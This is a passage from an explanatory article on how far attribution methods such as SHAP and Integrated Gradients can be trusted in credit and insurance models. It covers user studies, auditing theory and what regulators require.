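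Companies can't easily avoid this problem by choosing better explanations in advance, because none of the standard quality measures the team tested, such as deletion tests, was positively associated with how clear or how reassuring people found an explanation.

### Judging a whole model

Two years before their 200-person shortcut study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied people deciding whether a model was ready for release, which is a different job from reviewing a payment. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

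One model was sound. Another had learned a shortcut, because every breed in its training images had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. A third had trained on random labels, and a fourth had lost the weights of its last layer. In the remaining condition, a sound model had to classify breeds that were missing from its training data, which is a simple kind of distribution shift.

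Participants firmly rejected the models in the last three conditions, mainly because the models predicted the wrong breeds. The maps had little influence on their decision.

The shortcut model was harder to judge. The team tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, where its predictions should mostly have been right, so the maps had a chance to matter. Most participants did say that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image. The average ratings depended heavily on the attribution method:

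| Maps shown | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradients and SmoothGrad, people preferred the sound model by a wide margin. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the shortcut model slightly higher. That small gap may well be due to chance, but an auditor who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to hold the shortcut model back. The study also had no group that saw only the predictions, so it can't show how much the maps added. The later study included one.

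Even close study of the maps might not have helped participants with the unfamiliar breeds. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues computed attributions for small pictures of clothes, first with a model trained to recognise clothes and then with models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They compared the maps by visual similarity, where 1 means identical, and by the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

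| Other model trained on | Integrated Gradients, similarity | Integrated Gradients, ranking | SHAP, similarity | SHAP, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.067 |
| ImageNet | 0.67 | −0.002 | 0.38 | −0.045 |

The Integrated Gradients maps looked moderately alike, and a person would see something shaped like a shirt in both, although the pixel rankings were unrelated. The baseline may explain part of the resemblance. The team used the darkest possible image as the baseline, so the black background scores zero under any model and the outline of the garment stands out. The baseline can't explain all of it, since plain gradients have no baseline and their maps were about as similar.

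A program could detect the difference in rankings if it had a suitable model to compare against. A sensible-looking outline is weak evidence, for someone looking at a single attribution map, that the model was trained for the inputs it now receives.

Checking the predictions works well for dogs because people can recognise a pug, but nobody can tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about. People with nothing else to go on might rely more on the attributions, but the 2026 case reviews give little reason to expect that this would improve their decisions.

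### What outsiders can check

Participants in both studies could at least assume that the attributions were genuine. An applicant or a campaign group may not want to trust a lender's attributions, and usually can't run the model to check them.

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant and explains that it refuses everyone within a certain range of incomes and debts. She can check this by sharing her details with other applicants and asking for theirs. If someone in that range got a loan, the explanation was wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people would have to share their details to detect a wrong explanation this way.

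They treat an explanation for a person $x$ as a region $R_x$ around that person and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ inside the region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong output:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(X)\neq f(X)\mid X\in R_x\bigr]$$

The outsiders want to estimate how many of the lender's explanations have an error above some tolerance. They have a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the explanation for each.

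Only people inside a region can test the rule for that region. The crucial quantity is therefore the locality $\lambda$, which is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if the sample has at most

$$n=\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

people, then for any way of analysing it there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Here $\epsilon$ is the precision the outsiders want, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a sample that grows at about the same rate, so small regions are the real obstacle.

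When there are many features, the region an explanation covers can contain very few people. Suppose each explanation covers a band on every feature wide enough to include half of all applicants. With one feature, half the applicants fall in the region and can be used to test the explanation. With 21 independent features, as many as in AlMarri and colleagues' loan data, the share is $0.5^{21}$, or about one in two million, so a pool of a million applicants would contain, on average, less than one other person in the region. Real features are correlated, which raises the share, because people who resemble the applicant in income tend to resemble her in other ways too.

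The lender can't always solve this by offering larger regions. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different output from the other two. If a linear rule inside a ball is used to explain the model at a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 21 dimensions, that is about one part in 3.5 billion.

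The theorem describes the worst case. According to the paper, the outlook is better for tables with few columns, where some methods deliberately search for large regions. Even a successful check applies only to the current population. A rule might be wrong about 1% of the people in a region today. If a shift makes such people 30% of the region, the rule's error rate there rises to 30%, even if the model and the explanation stay the same.

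Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that these theorems don't cover Shapley values, because a SHAP score doesn't come with a region or a rule. The score therefore gives the applicant no statement about other people to test.

She can still test completeness if the lender gives her the model's output for the applicant and its average output on the baseline. If the baseline is fixed, she can also check that this average is the same for every applicant. But these checks catch few errors. In the opening example, the scores of +15 points for income and −5 for debts would still add up if a clerk had swapped them.

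*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), describes how a provider can deliberately make explanations look fair when the model is not.

### Access that would make checking possible

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's full specification or even its training data. They leave open exactly how much access is enough.

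For this kind of explanation, a good start would be to let the auditor run the model on inputs she chooses. She could then create applicants in a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. With 400 random inputs from the region, the standard error of her estimate is at most 2.5 percentage points, however small the region is. The inputs should resemble real people, so she also needs data on the population or good knowledge of it. Otherwise her queries would again be off-manifold.

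To verify SHAP scores, an overseer needs to be able to run the model, and she needs the baseline rows and settings that a disclosure card would list. She also needs the random seed, because repeated runs can differ. With these, recomputing the scores is routine. AlMarri and colleagues used roughly 440 model runs per loan, so checking 100 loans at that rate would take about 44,000 runs. If her scores match the lender's exactly, that confirms the lender calculated them correctly, but not that they predict how the model will behave after distribution shift.

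In a UK survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. US guidance from 2011 was more lenient, and suggested that banks in this position might rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

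### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits and stay alert to automation bias. The Act doesn't prescribe Shapley values or any other explanation technique. Its separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release deal most directly with future behaviour.

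Most of this is not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help developers comply. Until those standards are ready, lenders will find it hard to know whether a page of SHAP scores counts as enough transparency.

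Financial supervisors have thought more about explanation tools in particular. In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute that gives their own views, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple explicitly mention explainability, but many of the other requirements are hard to meet without it.

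They mainly propose letting firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it clearly outperforms simpler ones. In return, firms would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, and be ready to switch it off quickly. They also suggest that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs. That comparison is much closer to a test of distribution shift than any attribution is.

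The insurance supervisors' guidance of July 2025 also treats explaining a model separately from handling new conditions. It allows Shapley values to accompany complex models, but suggests considering a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. It says a system that can't be trusted in new or unexpected conditions should fail safely or hand over to a person, and it doesn't rely on explanations for those conditions.

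So these regulators mostly treat attributions as evidence of how a model reached its outputs, and look elsewhere for evidence of how it will behave. The Swiss financial supervisor is the closest to an exception. When it examines explainability in depth, it looks at what drives an application or how the application behaves under different conditions, to judge whether the results are robust. But the description of this practice doesn't say that attributions alone are enough, and an auditor can also test a model's behaviour directly.

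An attribution gives a customer little basis for predicting what a model will do, as one of the insurance supervisors' examples shows. In the example, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat, an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. She can't work out from this what she would pay if she moved house. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a different kind of explanation may be more suitable for ordinary consumers, such as telling someone that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower. The customer can test this prediction by paying off some debt and applying again, as long as the bank hasn't changed the model in the meantime.
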